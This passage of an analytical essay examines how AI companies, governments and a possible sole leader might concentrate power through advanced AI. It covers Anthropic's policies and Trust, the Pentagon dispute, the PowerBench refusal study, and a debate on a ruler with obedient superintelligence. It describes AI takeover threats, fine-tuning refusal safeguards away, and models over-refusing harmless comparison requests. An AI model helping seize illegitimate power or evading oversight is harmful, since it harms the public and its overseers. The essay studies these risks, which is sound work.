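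The condition follows from the company's reasons for dropping the general promise. If pausing is a mistake because reckless competitors would overtake Anthropic, it is no longer a mistake when no competitor is close enough to do so. If Anthropic were in the lead, it would also have to wait until it could show that its model was safe, whereas now it may continue when the tests are ambiguous.

Doubt about whether Anthropic has a lead, however, makes a slowdown less likely. Declaring a lead would oblige Anthropic to slow down, but to declare one it needs clear evidence about work that its competitors keep secret, and it admits that it will often lack the information. The obligation would also give it a reason to overestimate its competitors, much as it once had a reason to underestimate its own models.

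A pause would also use up the lead that justified it. Suppose Anthropic were eight months ahead and considered any lead over three months significant. If its competitors kept their usual pace, it could stop for five months at most. In late 2026 no company had a lead long enough for even that. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could stop for as long as it needed, but only if it was willing to hold everyone else back.

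Anthropic says the argument it would have to make should follow its recommendations for models this capable. One recommendation is that a developer show that even malicious insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require limits on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". If Anthropic were in the lead and followed its own recommendation, it would have to show that Dario Amodei could not misuse its AI in this way. Of all the promises that AI companies have made, this may come closest to restraining a sole leader.

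However, Amodei would help judge whether the argument was good enough, because he and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out the policy, make the final decision. Their decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when Anthropic justifies a risk largely by comparison with competitors' models. A sole leader would have no comparable competitors, so that check would no longer apply when Anthropic was most powerful. If Anthropic removed important information from its published risk report, an outside reviewer would see the full version and publish an opinion, but could not stop a release.

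The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves the lead condition unchanged and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The addition is a statement of intent, and the lead condition is only slightly firmer, since the board could delete it. The condition also concerns only how carefully a leader acts, so a leader could contain every risk of catastrophe and still keep the profits for itself.

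Anthropic has already had a lead in one field. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The decision cost Anthropic sales, though it also advertised the model. It was a careful choice, but it meant that one company decided which organisations could secure their software first.

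### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form OpenAI's for-profit arm adopted in 2025. Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The company also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses directors with this purpose in mind.

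The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic designed it so that they would have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it could elect depended on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised, with a majority due within four years. Directors appointed by the Trust became a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and reject a proposed reviewer, according to Anthropic (2026).

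Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company than the OpenAI Foundation is of OpenAI, but no attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one that binds OpenAI. Delaware law lets shareholders who own enough shares sue a public benefit corporation for ignoring its purpose, but it doesn't let the public sue.

A large enough majority of shareholders can also alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experiment, and required larger majorities as the Trust gained power. It did not say how large those majorities had to be when it announced the arrangement, so outsiders could not tell how hard the Trust would be to abolish.

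The public could learn the answer to that question if Anthropic lists on the stock market. Anthropic filed a draft registration statement with the American securities regulator on 1 June 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported, and could go public at a valuation above one trillion dollars. The draft was confidential, so the public learned nothing about the Trust from it. A public filing would have to describe the Trust, because buyers need to know that trustees with no money in the company can outvote them on who runs it. A listing would also spread the shares among many more people, which would make a large majority harder to assemble but would add owners who had bought the shares only for profit.

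The trustees have never opposed the company's leaders in public, so nobody knows how much power they have in practice. OpenAI's directors had a clear right to dismiss Altman and still lost the dispute. If Anthropic's AI did most of the company's work, the outcome of such a dispute might depend on whose instructions the AI followed.

### A rule against helping Anthropic seize power

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document describing the character and values it trains Claude to have. In it, Anthropic counts a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether by AI systems that escape human control or by people who use AI to seize power illegitimately. Those people could include Anthropic's employees or the company itself. Anthropic also sets a few absolute limits, one of which forbids Claude from helping any person or group take extreme and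 illegitimate control over society.

Anthropic's reasoning resembles Forethought's argument that coups become easier once AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse as a conscientious soldier might. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people behind it use fair means such as elections or better products, remain accountable to the courts and the press, and act openly.

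Such a rule could restrain a leader in practice. If an executive wanted to plan a coup, blackmail judges or flood a country with propaganda, every copy of Claude would refuse to help. He would have to recruit people, who might talk, or use a weaker model. The rule would work best against a lone employee who could use Claude but not retrain it.

It would work less well against a gradual takeover like the one in 80,000 Hours' story about Apex AI, because no single task in such a takeover looks like a seizure of power and Claude usually sees only its current task.

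Anthropic has refused some demands from powerful customers, including the Pentagon's demand that it drop its limits on military use of Claude. But those refusals do not show how the company would respond to a temptation of its own.

### Who could remove the rule

Anthropic trains Claude, so it could train the rule out. In 2023 it wrote that safeguards of this kind "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away", meaning removed with a little extra training. It estimated that this would cost less than 1% of the original training. It was worried then about people stealing the model, but its own engineers could remove the safeguards even more easily.

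An experiment on small models shows how adjustable such behaviour can be. For *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude write about 18,000 pieces of advice and fiction illustrating the values in its constitution, then used them to train small add-ons for other companies' open models. The add-ons made the models better at resisting attempts to trick them into giving harmful help, and whoever ran the model could turn the effect up or down with a single number. Add-ons trained on a handbook about careful work, which didn't cover values, made the models easier to trick, so developers can also weaken good behaviour by accident. The models were far smaller than Claude, and Anthropic trains values directly into its own models, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it for Claude.

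Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to undermine such changes. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie to its developers, sabotage their work or escape to avoid retraining. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify an AI's values, so people must be able to correct a model that has turned out badly. But this would also let a corrupt leader turn a good model into an obedient one. A model that resisted every change would stop that leader, but it would also keep any mistakes its makers had put into it, and people would depend on the AI's goodwill instead of the company's.

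The rule therefore depends on the people who could remove it. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that conflicts with the published constitution. This could catch a few engineers secretly building a disloyal Claude. It would help much less if the company's leaders ordered it, because they control the records and the AI that searches them. Outsiders can compare Claude's behaviour with the published constitution as long as they can still test it, but they could not test a version that Anthropic kept for its own use.

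### What models do when users seek power

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, measured how readily ordinary models help people gain power. They wrote 576 requests for help in changing who held power, varying the setting, the kind of power, the number of people affected and how powerful the user already was. They added 192 comparison requests that shifted no power but that models often refuse for other reasons. In October they reported the answers of 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones.

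| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Nobody's power changes (comparison) | 20.3% |

Every model refused more often when the user wanted to take power from someone than when the user only wanted to gain it. Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from one person and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. They were also somewhat more reluctant to shift power for users who already had more of it, though this appeared only when the researchers combined all the types of request. Both patterns are in the direction that someone worried about a sole leader would want.

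But the models helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. A few were strict and others rarely refused, with averages ranging from 1.0% to 35.1%. An average is a poor measure of safety when a person looking for help can choose the most compliant model.

The odds that a model refused a power-shifting request were about twice as high when the user claimed to be an AI agent. Models also tended to resist American users who wanted to take power from people in other countries, and were more willing to help others take power from Americans. Models from both countries showed this pattern, but the raw difference between the two sides of the rivalry was at most 1.7 percentage points.

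The study is a limited test of restraint. Refusing is not always right, since winning a promotion or a competitor's licence also takes power from someone. Models that refused many power grabs also refused many of the comparison requests, so the scores partly reflect general caution. Martorell and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which many people leave on. A single AI judge decided what counted as a refusal, and it treated partial help as help. It agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of 60 sampled answers, but the humans often disagreed among themselves.

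The users also stated their aim openly in a single message, whereas someone plotting a coup could divide the work into harmless pieces. A developer, unlike these users, could also retrain a model that refused.

### Amodei on the power of AI companies

In "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of January 2026, Amodei listed AI companies among those who might use AI to seize or abuse power, after the Chinese Communist Party and other governments. The companies control the data centres and the expertise, and some could influence many millions of users. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which mainly protects shareholders, could handle this risk. He suggested that companies might promise publicly not to stockpile weapons, use their products for propaganda or let one person use vast computing power without accountability. In an American television interview in November 2025, he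 had acknowledged that nobody elected him or Altman.

Amodei is more comfortable with a lead held by governments he trusts. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain a clear military advantage, even a temporary one, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated. As with the Baruch Plan, countries that accepted would have to trust the leading countries to keep their word for as long as the advantage lasted. Amodei hopes that a coalition would be harder to corrupt than a single state, which is plausible while its members can restrain one another. But the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 despite a wartime agreement to continue it, which suggests that the strongest member may stop heeding the others.

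### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on the first stage of training models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Sharma and Monalisa reported in the Indian Express that he said neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our ...". NDTV reported that by leaving he gave up his shares in the company, which had not yet vested. Some researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he said.

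One resignation can't show that a company is reckless, and many of his colleagues who know as much as he does have stayed. Sharma and Monalisa argue more broadly that each company can think itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. They ask why the firms that gain from moving first should decide how fast to go, and they say the public should not have to rely on employees to learn that something is wrong.

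Even so, employees are one of the few checks that worked here. Anthropic has promised not to make its staff sign agreements that stop them from raising safety concerns in public, and to protect those who report breaches of its policy. Coxon's departure also drew attention because AI companies compete for people like him. If models did the research, fewer people would know enough to warn anyone.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to letting in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk endorsed the essay.

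The commitment fits the lesson Anthropic drew when it rewrote its policy, because the company gives up little by hosting evaluators even if no competitor follows, whereas it might lose its place if it paused for long. The arrangement is as voluntary as OpenAI's, but evaluators inside the company might notice an attempt to retrain Claude for someone's private use.

If the industry agreed on a pace for AI development, the leading companies would probably stay close together, and none would be likely to gain a decisive lead. That would protect the public better than a leader's promise to behave well, unless the companies used the agreement to shut out everyone else.

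## What the US government and AI firms have promised and demanded

After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of its AI, the US government had to decide how to treat the company. The government can regulate and prosecute AI companies, buys their products, and can use a Korean War-era law to compel them to supply the armed forces. Its conduct in 2026 shows how far it accepted limits on its own use of AI. Its earlier and later agreements with AI companies show whether promises made to a state bind the companies.

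### What the Pentagon asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the dispute.

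In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

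The argument about surveillance explains why "lawful" did not satisfy him. Data brokers already sell intelligence agencies location data that the agencies would usually need a warrant to demand from a phone company. AI could combine such purchases into a profile of every citizen, perhaps without breaking any statute. On weapons, a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the defense secretary can rewrite it, so a government that promises to use AI only lawfully is promising to respect some limits that it can change by itself.

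### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

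Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

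Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the official justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the conclusion. The memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

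More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the ban, and the company estimated it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The Justice Department later retreated from Hegseth's announcement. It told the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

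### What rival firms accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman said the contract reflected OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its view that people must be responsible for the use of force, but OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard. Axios had reported a few days earlier that Musk's xAI accepted the same standard for classified work. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

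Some of the rivals' employees disagreed with their employers. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Competition between AI companies protects the public from any one of them, but it also weakens a company that refuses the government. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon lost some time and a model it liked. If a sole AI leader had refused, the Pentagon would have had no substitute. The company's limits might then have held, or the government might have had an overwhelming reason to take the technology by force, most obviously through the Defense Production Act.

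### The government's argument

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, who has acknowledged that nobody elected him. A commander under attack could not wait for the approval process that Michael described to the court. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

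In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) puts the case more moderately for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to one that supplies technology the military depends on and "reserves control over lawful military uses".

This argument would be strong if Anthropic could switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle, but Lin found it undisputed that once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read what officials asked it. Anthropic's two limits were only written conditions of sale, which the Pentagon could refuse. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

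The argument also assumes that voters can see what their government does with AI. Military and intelligence agencies keep much of their work secret, as they did with the size of the atomic stockpile. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon used Claude for either of the forbidden purposes while the limits applied, but that means little because Anthropic could not see how officials used it. Even if elected officials should have the last word on lawful use, that does not entitle them to punish a supplier for disagreeing in public.

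### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
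| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | The court permanently blocked the designation | The designation stays in force |

Lin had blocked the measures temporarily on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

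The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the beginning, refusing in April to suspend the other designation during the war with Iran. According to Clearinghouse, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI.

In September the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the way Anthropic trained Claude was enough to make it a risk, because the training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never changed the model again. The court agreed that the Pentagon had skipped a procedure the law requires before a designation, but decided that this had not affected the outcome.

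Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on two incidents. In one, Claude would not answer some questions from a government agency's researchers. In the other, Anthropic claimed that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had considered what seem to be the same incidents and given them little weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had fixed the problem promptly. Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that his company did not object to the operation.

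Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malice. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). This is an exaggeration if it means nobody can limit that power, since Lin blocked one of the two designations and Congress could rewrite the law behind the other. But the ruling does widen the secretary's power. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that officials may now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

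The ruling also weakens the protection against a coup that a model trained to refuse, like Claude, might offer. If a model's readiness to refuse counts as a security risk, the government can exclude models trained this way and buy more compliant ones. The Pentagon may have good reasons to want reliable software in a war, but the same software would work just as reliably for a president trying to stay in office illegally.

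### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

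Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only once. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

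The ban hurt Anthropic but did not cripple it. The company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier might have given in. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

The government also kept using Anthropic's models after banning them. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. In April the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports cited by Lin, who took this cooperation as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that Anthropic was hard to replace, which gave it some protection that did not come from the courts.

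The government respected some limits. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and Lin noted that officials had complied with her temporary order for more than five months. But the government would not accept a supplier's own limits, and when one insisted on them, it tried to damage that supplier's whole business. Lin's court stopped it from going further.

### The commitments of 2023

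In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study the risks to society, and work on its greatest problems. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. They carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

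Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published. The two agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

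| Company | Share of the 30 questions satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The 16 companies scored 53% on average for keeping their promises. They did best where a promise also served their business. For example, all 16 published their models' capabilities, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with its AI Safety Institute. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic reported a programme against insider threats, the protection most relevant to stopping an executive or engineer from secretly using a powerful model.

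These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it. Some high scores also mean little. The average for labelling AI-made content was 92%, partly because companies that make no sound or images automatically received full marks. The commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues had to invent their own standards for judging, for example, whether a company "protects children". The study also cannot show whether the companies would have acted the same way without their promises.

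In October 2023 Biden went further, issuing an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but left the voluntary commitments in place. Legal requirements protect people only as long as those in power want to keep them, and this one depended on the president alone.

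### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic signed it four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's ban. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

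The accord has no legal force. That month, NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". If a company dismissed its auditor, nobody could sue it for breaking the accord.

An outside auditor is still an improvement on 2023, when the companies agreed to no checks. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and that the public be able to verify them. Whether the auditors will help depends on who chooses them, what they can see and whether they can publish unfavorable findings. A company that controls all three could satisfy the accord with very little scrutiny. The accord also covers how companies control themselves and does not limit what the government does with the models it buys, so it would not have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon had it existed in February.

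### State laws with penalties

Two states have made some of these promises compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation in California and $3 million for a repeated violation in New York. California also forbids companies to mislead the public about catastrophic risks or to punish employees who report them. But the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

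Most of these provisions would have little effect on a company far ahead of all others. A fine of $1 million is trivial to a company that can raise $81.3 billion in one sale of shares. Published frameworks work mainly by letting customers, investors and rivals react, and a sole leader would have less to fear from them. The duties most likely to matter are those that reveal what happens inside the company. California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send summaries of those assessments to the state. This matters because a leader might keep its best system for internal use. Whistleblower protections would help as long as the company still employed people who knew enough to report what it was doing.

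Those duties give officials a warning, but officials would still have to act on it before the company gained a decisive strategic advantage, while they could still enforce a court order against it. If the sole leader were the federal government, the state laws would give almost no protection, because states cannot regulate how the Pentagon uses AI. Protection would then depend on Congress, the federal courts and the voters.

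## A ruler with an obedient superintelligence

Suppose Congress, the courts and the voters all failed to act in time, and one person controlled a superintelligence that did whatever he intended. Nobody has ever held such a position. The rulers in the earlier cases all needed helpers and could lose power. Some people think a ruler who feared and needed nobody would treat people better than those rulers did.

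Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, makes the fullest argument for this view. In 2026 he debated the question online with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged about ten rounds of private drafts over a month and still disagreed when they published their final statements. Both would rather that nobody built such a system, or that its makers gave it human morality instead of making it obey one person.

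### Herd's case for secure power

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) starts from the claim that circumstances shape people's characters more than most of us think. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He thinks most people wish others more good than harm and behave well when they are safe and comfortable, but that competition makes them worse. Past rulers faced some of the harshest competition, since a king who lost his throne might also lose his life and see his family tortured. Their advisers also had strong reasons to lie to them.

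An obedient superintelligence would remove these pressures. Nobody could overthrow its owner, who would have more wealth than he could use and could get an honest answer to any question. Herd concludes that secure power "purifies". A mildly kind person would become kinder over decades or centuries of talking with a wise adviser and hearing from his critics.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99% if one person controls a superintelligence and can keep control for as long as they like. He puts the chance of a horrible outcome, under someone who lacks empathy or enjoys cruelty, at 1 to 10%. The two ranges leave almost no probability for a merely poor outcome, such as the ruler forgetting about everyone else. Herd calls his guesses unreliable and says he has spent limited time on the subject and found almost no other close analysis of it.

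He also expects the first years could be rough. He thinks a small group that cooperated would be safer than one person, and safer still if it followed the public's wishes. He accepts a single ruler mainly because he fears the alternative more, in which millions of people have AI that could invent weapons and build still stronger AI. The most vicious of them might strike first, and preventing that would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold ultimate power anyway.

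### Greed, lies and famine

Herd thinks most people are decent, and he blames greed and ignorance for the cruelty of so many rulers. Leopold II brutalised the Congolese for rubber, and Americans drove out Native Americans for land. Russian nobles kept their serfs because freeing them would have made the nobles poor, and nobles facing ruin committed some of the worst abuse. (Herd says he learned everything he knows about serfdom by asking two AI models.) A ruler whose machines could make anything would gain nothing by taking people's land or labour.

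Leopold fits this account only in part. He was safe in Belgium and rich before he claimed the Congo, so neither fear nor poverty explains what he did there. He wanted more money, and he spent much of what he made on palaces and monuments at home. Unlimited wealth would end greed like his only if some amount could satisfy it.

Herd thinks that famines from bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as dictators' malice, though he admits that the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler did not want but accepted. In one of his examples, a regional party chief promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. Herd also mentions Mao's campaign against sparrows, which ate insects as well as grain. Herd expects a loyal superintelligence to prevent such blunders.

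The deaths that rulers accepted are harder for him to explain. In January 1933, when peasants in Ukraine were starving, Stalin ordered officials to stop them from leaving to look for food. In 1959 Mao dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward, and afterwards few officials dared to report the hunger. Better information helps only if the ruler wants it and cares enough to act on it.

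One critic told Herd that his argument amounted to saying that real dictatorship has never been tried. The critic thought that decent people don't hurt others even when they could profit, so a profit motive does not excuse someone who commits an atrocity. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler with a superintelligence. That is a fair reply about rubber and land, but people also use force to get things that machines can't make. Herd himself writes that nobles who sexually exploited their serfs did so mostly out of desire, not cruelty. He told another reader that a ruler who was not very sadistic would rather have partners who liked him, but that is a guess about the ruler's character and has nothing to do with the ruler's wealth.

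### cousin_it's case for spreading power

cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from Leopold, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same years. In his view, how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on how much more power the rulers have. He accepts that a ruler with advanced AI would have no economic reason to exploit anyone. But the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans either, and that didn't protect them.

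An even richer ruler could easily spare some land and resources for creatures he liked. cousin_it asks why those creatures should be us, since the ruler could keep the people he preferred and discard the rest, or have his machines create new beings that pleased him more.

cousin_it expects several rulers to be worse than one, because looking after ordinary people uses up resources, so the rulers who cared least would win. Herd holds a similar view but would respond by letting as few people as possible control powerful AI, while cousin_it would let as many people as possible have it.

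His historical example is India, where famines killed many millions under British rule and, he says, never happened again after independence. He overstates this, because thousands may have died in the Bihar food crisis of 1966 and 1967, but India has since had no famine on the scale of Bengal's in 1943. The economist Amartya Sen credited elections and a free press, which put pressure on a government to prevent starvation. British officials in Bengal knew a lot about the hunger, so the example also counts against Herd's view that ignorance causes most famines.

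Less convincingly, cousin_it argues that defences against weapons improve along with threats, so that one person's AI could cure a virus that someone else's AI had designed. But speed matters too. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but the first Americans outside the trials received it that December, after the virus had killed about 300,000 people in the United States. Herd points out that a defender also has to succeed against every kind of weapon, while an attacker needs only one that works.

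### Comfort, admiration and advice

Readers of the debate found other weak points in Herd's argument. One thought that comfort makes people complacent. People tend to question themselves when something has gone wrong, and a ruler with endless pleasures could always distract himself. This reader asked Herd to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks a superintelligence for and never faces difficulty unless he requests it. Hardly anyone would expect that child to grow into the best version of himself.

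Herd's optimism relies on the ruler having plenty of time, because over centuries he needs to ask only once how to become wiser. The same reader objected that he might first ask for something else that permanently changed him. Suppose that each day there is a small chance p that he makes a request that permanently sets him on a good path, and a small chance q that he makes one that permanently sets him on a bad path. The chance that the good request comes first is about p/(p + q). If the two are equally likely, this chance is one half, and another thousand years does not improve it.

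Another reader observed that many people who are already safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might try to control what people say and believe. Herd answered that the easiest way to be liked is to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of him, which "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". Many people would count that kind of control among the worst things a ruler could do. In his longer essay, Herd lists mind control as a risk and says it seems evil, but he expects forced praise to lose much of its appeal.

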